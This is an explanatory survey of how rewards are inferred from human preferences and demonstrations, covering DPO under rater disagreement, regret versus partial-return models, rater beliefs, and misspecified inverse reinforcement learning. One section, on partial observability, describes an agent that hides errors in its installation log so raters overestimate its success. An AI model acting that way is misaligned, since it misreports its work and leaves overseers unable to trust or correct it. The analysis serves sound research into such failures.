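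Shirali and colleagues use two answers per person to improve DPO. For a pair with mean reward gap $m$ and variance $V$ between people, the share who prefer the better response is approximately

$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only $\sigma(m)$. The corrected method includes the extra term, using pairs of answers from the same person to estimate $V$. In a simulation with three types of rater and 40 possible responses, DPO favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward. The formula assumes modest disagreement, so the approximation fails completely in the joke example, where $V$ is about 25.

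If every type of rater answers every pair, and the types answer independently, a developer can recover the mean reward gap exactly. The odds that all types choose $x$ rather than all choosing $y$ are the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of their reward gaps, and dividing it by the number of types gives the mean. The developer can therefore keep only the unanimous cases and fit DPO to them, using a rescaled gap.

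Shirali and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's data, relabelled by three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. They resampled the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Using these unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

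The amount of feedback wasted rises steeply with disagreement. If ten people represent the joke's audience, seven at +1 and three at −10, they agree unanimously about once in 10,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every case of disagreement. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results avoids this waste, but the developer must know each rater's type. The developer also needs enough answers from each type, unless the models are partially pooled so that estimates for types with few answers draw on data from the rest.

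## Stating what the rater was judging

A developer who knows which rater gave each answer still has to decide what the rater was judging. Someone who compares two short clips of a robot may judge what the robot achieved, how well it chose its moves, or how good a position it ended in. The developer has to build one of these assumptions into the preference model before using it to infer rewards from the choices. If the assumption is wrong, the rewards can be wrong even when all raters agree and the link function is correct.

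### Reward collected or quality of decisions

Most reward models for clips assume that raters compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. With $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, this gives

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{t\in A}r_t-\sum_{t\in B}r_t\Bigr)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters compare regret instead, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward, on average, that an agent can still collect from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ has

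$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Bigl(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_n)\Bigr)$$

A clip's regret is the reward available at its start, minus the sum of the reward collected in the clip and the reward still available at its end. The probability that the rater prefers clip A to clip B is $\sigma(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)$.

Suppose a van on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination, so $V^*$ is minus the number of moves left. In two clips, the van starts five moves away. It makes two moves towards the destination in one clip and two moves away from it in the other.

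| | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial return model predicts that raters will be indifferent between the clips, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first 98% of the time. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return wrongly favours the car heading for the wall, because it has lost no reward so far.

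When luck plays a part, regret judges the decision and ignores the outcome. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the average total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The general formula is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a 1% chance of paying 50. Buying it loses 0.5 points on average, so the regret is 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins, but the partial return is 49 if it wins. A rater could sensibly judge the purchase by either standard.

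The two models give the same predictions if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. Their predictions differ when a clip stops partway.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Suppose raters judge by regret and compare every pair of clips of a given length as often as the developer likes. Knox and colleagues prove that any reward function that fits these choices has the same best policies as the true one, even if its rewards differ. The top-ranked clips have zero regret, and they are exactly the clips in which every decision was optimal. Together they show which actions are best in each situation.

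Partial return has no such guarantee, even if raters do judge by it. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5, and the agent should refuse. In both cases, raters who never make mistakes prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing. Noisy raters would reveal the difference, but only through very rare mistakes. Under the logistic curve, they would prefer the safe option to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9.

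A more practical problem is that comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt did no harm with chatbot responses, but adding one to the reward for every move in a clip can reverse the task. If the developer adds 2 to the reward for every move in the van example, each move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. The difference in return between two clips of equal length is unchanged, so both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. But a van trained on the second one will avoid its destination forever. Comparing a clip that ends early with one that doesn't helps, because the constant is then added a different number of times in each.

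Single-step clips also provide no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Changing the discount factor can change the best policy without changing how raters who judge by partial return compare these clips. Chatbot training normally uses single-step clips, since raters compare one response with another.

### How people judged a delivery game

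Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In their game, a van on a 10-by-10 grid earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and both end the game. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, and squares may contain coins that add 1 point or roadblocks that subtract 1. Participants learned the rules by playing, with points presented as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

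The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate each clip's return and regret. They fitted only a scale factor for each model and measured the average loss on held-out choices.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits better, though neither model predicts individual choices well. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return. Participants still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, which partial return alone can't explain.

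The researchers then learned rewards from the preferences and used them to train a van. With about 180 preferences or more, the regret and partial return models both always produced near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The test gave the partial return model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the van trained with the partial return model drove worse than one moving at random.

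Regret has a drawback too, because fitting it means recomputing the best possible future reward each time the estimated rewards change. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance. That is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a chatbot.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, most reward models for clips rest on the wrong assumption, yet many of them work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Partial return and regret are both sums over steps, so the standard method fits one number per step in either case. If raters judge by regret, that number estimates the optimal advantage:

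$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The advantage is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any worse one. In the van example, every move has a true reward of −1. The model instead learns 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away from it.

Using these numbers as rewards does little harm. No action scores above 0, so the highest possible total is 0, which the agent gets by choosing the best action at every step. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Learning can also be faster, because each action's score immediately shows whether it was a mistake. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on estimated advantages than when trained on the true rewards.

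The problem comes from errors in the estimate, including the undetermined constant. Suppose every score in the van example is 1.2 too high. A move forward then scores 1.2 and a move back scores -0.8, so going forward and back adds 0.4 to the total. A van that maximises its total will do this forever and never arrive. Scores that are too low can cause failures in a task that shouldn't end. For a patrol robot, every step of the best route should score 0. If the estimate is 0.01 too low and later rewards count fully, the total penalty for patrolling eventually exceeds the penalty for any accident that would end the patrol, such as driving down the stairs.

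An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each situation avoids both problems, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that treats the scores as rewards and maximises their total. The two agents' performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better.

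A developer who isn't sure how raters judge can include clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step. This pulls the highest score in each situation towards 0, though not all the way. The method also suits raters who judge by partial return, because it helps determine the constant for them too.

The 2023 paper applies the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, even when that response is part of a longer conversation. If the score is a reward, this training ignores everything that happens later. If it is an optimal advantage, the highest-scoring response is also the best one for the whole conversation. The code is the same in both cases, and how raters judge determines which case applies. Suppose a user asks for help with a program but leaves out the error message. A rater who judges only the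 response may prefer a plausible guess, while one who thinks about the whole conversation may prefer a request for the message. The paper doesn't test which way chatbot raters judge. Raters may differ, in which case the standard each one uses would itself be hidden context.

### When raters expect too much of the learner

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that this assumption can produce a worse policy. They imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if raters prefer it and the trained car steers imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

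They illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or continue to a second choice, where one action wins 10 and the other loses 10. A perfect agent would always win, so raters who assume perfection almost always prefer to continue. But if the trained agent chooses the winning action only 40% of the time, continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, and following the raters' preference leaves the agent worse off than taking the safe option. Raters who knew the agent's success rate would prefer the safe option 88% of the time.

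Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage in the preference model with the advantage under the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow. Ideally, the rater's expectation leads to the best policy the agent can learn from the available comparisons. Expecting optimal behavior is right only if the agent can learn any policy and has unlimited, noise-free comparisons. In a simplified setting, they prove that an error of $\delta$ in the rater's estimate of one action's value lowers the trained policy's return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 100 times the error, so on long tasks the bound allows a large loss even when the error is small.

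They also trained agents on a small grid with cliffs, using simulated raters. Each agent took a random action some of the time, and the raters made varying assumptions about how often. The table gives the average return after training.

| Share of random actions | Raters assume none | Raters assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

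Correct beliefs clearly helped the agent that made the most mistakes and helped slightly at 30%, but made the result worse at 10%. The objection holds for agents that make many mistakes, but the experiment doesn't support the rule that more accurate beliefs always give a better policy.

Real raters' beliefs seem to affect their choices. Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers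 that participants gave with extreme confidence. The researchers also didn't train a car on the answers, so the study doesn't show that correcting raters' beliefs improves driving.

### Changing the raters to suit the model

Instead of changing the model, a developer can try to make raters judge the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery game. They tried three interventions:

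- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while they compared clips. This is possible only when the developer already knows the true rewards.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it, with feedback. In a follow-up, they then judged clips from a different game, set in space.
- **Changing the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

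The table shows how often participants chose the clip that the target model ranks higher, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

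Every intervention moved participants significantly towards partial return. Only two, showing the numbers and training in the same game, moved them significantly towards regret, perhaps because people were already closer to regret. In every row, regret predicted the untreated participants' choices better than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result. In a version of the game with random teleports, changing the question had no significant effect on agreement with either target model.

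The experiments on training people and on changing the question used very small samples. The main tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they count each choice as a separate observation even though each group's choices came from nine or ten people. In the same-game training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the untreated group for poor comprehension or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Some of the difference between those groups could reflect who remained.

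Better agreement usually led to better rewards, but not always. Training people to use partial return in the same game raised their agreement from 54% to 76%, yet the rewards learned from their choices often produced poor driving. (The paper concludes that all the training helped, but its results include this exception.) The undetermined constant probably caused the poor driving, since few comparisons included a clip that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results. So even when raters follow the assumed model more closely, their comparisons may not contain enough information to identify the reward.

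These interventions may remove bias or only move it, depending on what the raters would otherwise have reported. In the van example, people trained to use partial return should split evenly between driving towards the destination and driving away from it. The model would then fit perfectly, but these comparisons would no longer show which direction is better. The developer would have to learn that from other clips, such as ones that reach the destination. Without such clips, the intervention has only moved the error from the model to the data.

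The participants noticed some of this loss. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked those trained in the same game how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The researchers could check the learned rewards because they knew the true ones, which a chatbot developer doesn't. If raters learn a rule that leaves out factual accuracy, their answers will become more consistent and the preference model will fit better, but the chatbot will learn to ignore accuracy. So high agreement after training is weak evidence that the reward is right.

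Changing the question carries less of this risk when the new wording names the attribute to be judged, as Thurstone required. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately asking for both kinds of judgement. For a lottery, one set of answers would show that winning is better than losing, and the other that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with a clear question and a good rule can still judge wrongly if they can't see all of the behaviour. Suppose an agent installs software and the rater sees only its log. A working installation is worth 3 and a failed one 0. When the log contains no errors, the rater believes there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, so they value a clean log at 2.7. They value a log with an error at 0.

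One agent reports its errors and succeeds 50% of the time. Another hides its errors, which makes problems harder to fix, and succeeds 40% of the time.

| | True average reward | Average reward the rater believes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Hides errors | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The second agent is worse but looks twice as good. When both agents fail, the outcomes are equally bad, but the rater prefers the log with the hidden error 94% of the time.

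Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, and choose according to the reward they expect under those beliefs. Standard RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to raters. The paper proves that if this policy isn't truly the best one, it must do at least one of two things compared with the best policy. It makes raters overestimate its performance more, as the agent that hides errors does, or it gives up real reward to stop raters underestimating it, for example by spending more time on long progress reports than they are worth.

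A developer who knows what raters believe can sometimes correct for those beliefs. In the installation example, the comparisons put a clean log 2.7 above a log with an error. If the developer knows that raters take a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success, a working installation must be worth 2.7/0.9 = 3 more than a failed one. This estimate depends heavily on the probability the developer assumes. At 60%, the same data would imply a difference of 4.5. If every agent hid its errors, all the logs would look alike, and no belief model could recover the difference. The correction is also useful only if training can score what really happened instead of the log.

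Measuring beliefs precisely is difficult, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, look for conditions under which a less exact belief model is enough. They make a preliminary proposal that the internal representations of large AI models might stand in for raters' beliefs. Such a model would have to reproduce the rater's mistakes as well as their knowledge. For the installation log, it would need to output the rater's 90%, even if only 40% of clean logs come from working installations.

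## Inferring rewards from demonstrated behaviour

People also reveal what they want by what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour, reversing the usual task of finding good behaviour for given rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function to act on. A reward function still applies in situations the demonstrator never faced, where copying the demonstrator offers little guidance.

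Statistically, little changes from the comparison case. The data are situations $s_t$ and the actions $a_t$ that people took in them. The modeller assumes a formula $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of each action, given rewards with parameters $\theta$, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the formula is wrong, the estimate again converges to a pseudo-true value. This value minimises the KL divergence averaged over the situations people were in, so it depends on how often each situation occurs, just as it depended on comparison frequencies before.

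### Three assumptions about how people act

As in the regret model, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the average total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning makes one of three assumptions:

- **Optimality.** The person always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The person takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a)}$. At $\lambda=0$ they act at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they approach optimality. (Many papers call this constant $\beta$, which here already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.)
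- **Maximum causal entropy.** The person maximises the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t+\alpha H_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $H_t$ is the entropy of their choice at step $t$, which measures how random it is, and $\alpha$ is how much they value randomness.

When there are two actions, Boltzmann rationality is the Bradley–Terry model with $\lambda Q^*$ in place of the reward. All three assumptions treat the person as simply doing the task rather than performing it to teach an observer.

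Papers sometimes treat the second and third as the same, but they differ in what the person expects to do later. A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes now but plans as if every later choice will be perfect. Under maximum causal entropy, having many options later is valuable in itself. Suppose one door leads to a single item worth 1, and another leads to a choice among ten items worth 0 each. With $\lambda=\alpha=1$ and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the first door 73% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the second door is worth $\log 10$, or 2.3, so the person picks the first door 21% of the time. A modeller who assumes maximum causal entropy and watches the Boltzmann-rational person would infer that each of the ten items is worth −2.3.

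### A walker who plans four blocks ahead

Suppose a person is standing on a corner next to a snack bar worth 1 to them. A restaurant worth 5 is eight blocks away. They plan only four blocks ahead, so the restaurant doesn't affect their decision and they value walking on at 0. With $\lambda=2$, they choose the snack bar with probability $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%.

A modeller knows $\lambda$ and the value of the snack bar but assumes that the person plans the whole route. The restaurant's estimated value $R$ then has to satisfy

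$$\sigma\bigl(2(1-R)\bigr)=0.88$$

which gives $R=0$. The modeller concludes that the person doesn't want the restaurant at all, and would conclude the same if it were worth 500. The model predicts the observed choices perfectly. The error matters once someone uses the reward elsewhere: a driverless taxi that could reach either place in a minute would take the person to the snack bar.

A modeller who knew about the four-block limit would see that these choices contain no information about the restaurant and would keep their prior estimate. In this case, making no inference is therefore better than using the Boltzmann model.

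Now suppose the modeller also watches the person on a second corner, which has an identical snack bar but is only two blocks from the restaurant. There the person walks on to the restaurant 99.97% of the time. The Boltzmann model has one value of $R$ for both corners, and the fit depends on how much of the data comes from each:

| Share of choices observed at the far corner | Fitted value of the restaurant |
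|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.17 |
| 0% | 5 |

Even when nine in ten choices come from the near corner, the estimate is less than half the true value. Comparing the two corners does at least reveal the problem, because no single value of $R$ fits the choices from both.

### When irrational behaviour is more informative

It would be natural to expect irrational people to be harder to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false if the modeller knows how the person is irrational. They started from the Bellman update, which a perfect planner repeats until the values stop changing:

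$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Changing one part of the formula at a time gave eight kinds of irrational planner. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann planner. Distorting $P$ gives a planner that overestimates its control over chance, or one that is optimistic or pessimistic. Other changes make the planner averse to losses, attentive only to the best moment of an experience, or short-sighted in one of three ways.

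The researchers simulated these planners in 20 small random environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. There were 64 possible reward functions, and the modeller calculated the exact probability of each after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. Inference was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. With 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, all but loss aversion, produced better inference than perfect rationality when each was set to its best strength, and optimism did best. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

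A second environment, a slippery 5-by-5 grid, shows how optimism can make a person's preferences easier to infer. Moves don't go as intended 20% of the time, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Near the hole, a rational person moves away from it whichever of two rewards they prefer. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the one they prefer, which reveals their preference.

The third environment was a simulated motorway in which a driver merges between two cars. Chan and colleagues considered four possible reward functions and varied how far ahead the driver planned.

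| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver with the longest planning horizon revealed almost nothing about its reward function. Inferences from its behaviour were right 25% of the time, the same as guessing among the four candidates. That driver merged in much the same way whatever it cared about, while drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

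Noise in people's choices can help with inferring their rewards for the same reason. Chan and colleagues prove that in some one-step choices, a perfectly rational person's policy carries no information about which possible reward is true, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it exactly. Thurstone's scale likewise depended on people being inconsistent.

These benefits disappear when the modeller assumes the wrong kind of irrationality. Chan and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann model with $\lambda=10$ to each of the other planners. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between correctly modelled kinds of irrationality. In some cases the result was worse than the prior, as it was for the walker. With 64 equally likely reward functions, this means a log loss above 4.16.

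The result can be this poor because errors accumulate over a demonstration. If a wrong model makes each of 30 actions look twice as probable under some false reward as under the true one, the odds against the true reward grow by a factor of about a billion. Log loss penalises this overconfidence heavily. A robot that acted on the estimate might do better than the score suggests, since the same action can be best under two quite different reward functions. In the motorway test, a second inference method recovered a poor estimate from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, but acting on it earned 86% of the normalised return.

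An approximate model of a person's irrationality was often good enough. When the modeller assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength, inference usually worked better than it did assuming Boltzmann rationality. It also worked better when the modeller mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. In the walker example, a modeller who guessed a limit of six blocks instead of four would still draw no conclusion about a restaurant eight blocks away. But the people in these experiments were all simulated, and each had a single, constant bias, whereas real people have several at once.

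### Options the person never had

Fitting a Boltzmann model also requires a list of the actions the person was choosing among. The developer knows this list when raters compare two responses, but has to guess it for demonstrations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the guess is wrong.

In their introductory example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 1 more to the shopper than the cheap pack, or 1 less. With $\lambda=2$, one purchase raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 88%, and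 three purchases raise it above 99%. The robot should not update at all, because the shopper noticed only one option.

Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by which options the robot wrongly included or left out, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option. To compare the classes, they simulated demonstrators crossing four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. Each class had 24 cases. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the error helped.

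| Class | Robot's list of options | Best option available to | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Person and robot's list | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Person and robot's list | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Person and robot's list | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

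The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The first three averages are tiny compared with the variation between cases. For A1 and A2, a theorem also shows that if the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, swapping the person's list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. The gains and losses therefore cancel when each pair of lists is as likely as the swapped pair.

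B3 has far higher regret on average, though one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of that average. The damage is greatest when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list. The robot then infers that the person deliberately rejected every better option, and it learns roughly the opposite of what the person wants. In one simulated case, a person whose only routes were long and crossed lava picked the slightly better one. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes.

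Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less. A long list is less likely to omit something the person could have done, but it doesn't help with inattention, because it also adds options the person may never have thought of. The peanut example belongs to B2 because the robot's list contains everything the shopper noticed and one better option. The robot still learns the opposite of the truth, a result that B2 rules out only when the person had at least two options to choose from. The paper's one test of a realistic bias is also in B2. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled "goal", although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The regret was 0.67, almost three times the average for B2.

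### How much damage a small error can do

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans had already warned about these problems in 2017, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Freedman and colleagues cite that work in saying that models of people will probably always be somewhat wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning is then usable only if a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Two groups have published theorems on this question that seem to disagree.

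Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one negative and one positive result. The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters.

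The construction makes the demonstrator overvalue exactly the actions in the dataset. Suppose actions range from 0 to 1 and the true reward favours actions near 0, but the demonstrator overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the dataset is a single action at 1, the modeller infers a reward that favours actions near 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the demonstrator hardly ever acts inside it, so their overall behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts, and such a dataset would hardly ever occur. Hong and colleagues regard the case as adversarial and unlikely in practice.

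Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Then, if $\tilde\theta$ are the fitted parameters and $\theta^*$ the true ones,

$$\text{average of }\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average of } D_{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

where the divergence is measured at the true reward, in the situations the person visits. With unlimited data, the reason is simple. The fitted parameters minimise the loss, and because of the curvature, any parameters at distance $d$ from them have a loss at least $cd^2/2$ higher. But the loss at the true parameters exceeds the minimum by at most the divergence. So $cd^2/2$ can't be larger than the divergence.

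The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error in the parameters requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. The bound can also be very loose. For the walker, the divergence at the true reward is 6.7, because the model gives the snack bar a probability of about 1 in 3,000 and the person chooses it 88% of the time. If the restaurant's value can lie anywhere from 0 to 5, $c$ is about 0.0013, and the bound allows an error of about 100, while the actual error is 5. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the model, that bound is 400, which is too large to rule out almost anything.

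Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. On three grids, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal worth 3, like the snack bar and the restaurant. As the researchers made these people more short-sighted or more overconfident about their control, the divergence and the reward error rose together, without sudden jumps. The same happened in the game Lunar Lander. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. As the modeller's assumptions moved from near-perfect play towards that policy, the estimate of the landing pad's location became more accurate. In every experiment, though, the modeller had to infer only one number.

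Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate instead allow the reward to be any function of the situation, the action and what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors each behaviour model tolerates exactly, given unlimited data:

- A Boltzmann fit finds the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and, in each situation, takes the best actions most often. The walker fails this condition at the far corner.
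- A Boltzmann fit ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though possibly with a different $\lambda$. Maximum causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong $\alpha$.
- The optimality model tolerates no error at all.
- None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead.

A wrong $\lambda$ does not change the ranking because it only rescales the rewards. If the person has $\lambda=1$ and the modeller assumes 2, every fitted reward is half its true size. That size still matters in training with a KL penalty.

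Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. In 2023 they had expected that it would presumably give one. The paper measures error with a distance called STARC, which removes from each reward function everything that can't affect how policies rank, scales what remains to the same length, and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no bound on this distance below 0.5 holds for every reward function. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two reward functions. The same is true of wrong beliefs about where actions lead.

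Suppose, for example, that a loan pays 95 now and costs 100 one period later. To someone with a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so a Boltzmann-rational person takes it half the time. A modeller who assumes a factor of 0.96 needs rewards that make the loan worth 0 at that factor. A payment of 0 and a cost of 0 would fit, but so would a payment of 9,600 and a cost of 10,000. Both fit the person's choices equally well, yet at the person's real discount factor the second loan is worth 9,600 − 9,500 = 100, twenty times as much as the restaurant. Assuming the wrong probabilities for a lottery can have the same effect, since a bet that is fair at one set of odds isn't fair at slightly different ones, and the stakes can be arbitrarily large.

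The same mistake causes a small error when the unknown is a single number. Suppose a far-sighted walker discounts by 0.95 per block and the modeller assumes 0.96. The restaurant eight blocks away is worth $5\times0.95^8=3.3$ at the corner, so the modeller infers a value of $3.3/0.96^8=4.6$ instead of 5, an error of 8%.

The loan also explains why Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't contradict the theorem. If the payment and the cost can both vary freely, many combinations lead to the same choices. The likelihood is then flat in some directions, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

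A second theorem in the 2024 paper concerns small errors in observed behaviour. For any behaviour model in which choices vary continuously with rewards, two people can behave almost identically even though their rewards are as far apart as possible under STARC. This is partly because people can be nearly indifferent between options. If one person values tea 0.001 above coffee and another values it 0.001 below, then with $\lambda=1$ they choose tea 50.025% and 49.975% of the time, respectively. Their reward parameters are very close, but their STARC distance is 1.

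| | Hong and colleagues, positive result | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Parameters that the data identify | Any reward function, unless restricted |
| Error in the behaviour model | Average KL divergence in visited situations | A small change in the policy, the discount factor or the effects of actions |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
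| Must hold for | The average dataset | Every reward function allowed |
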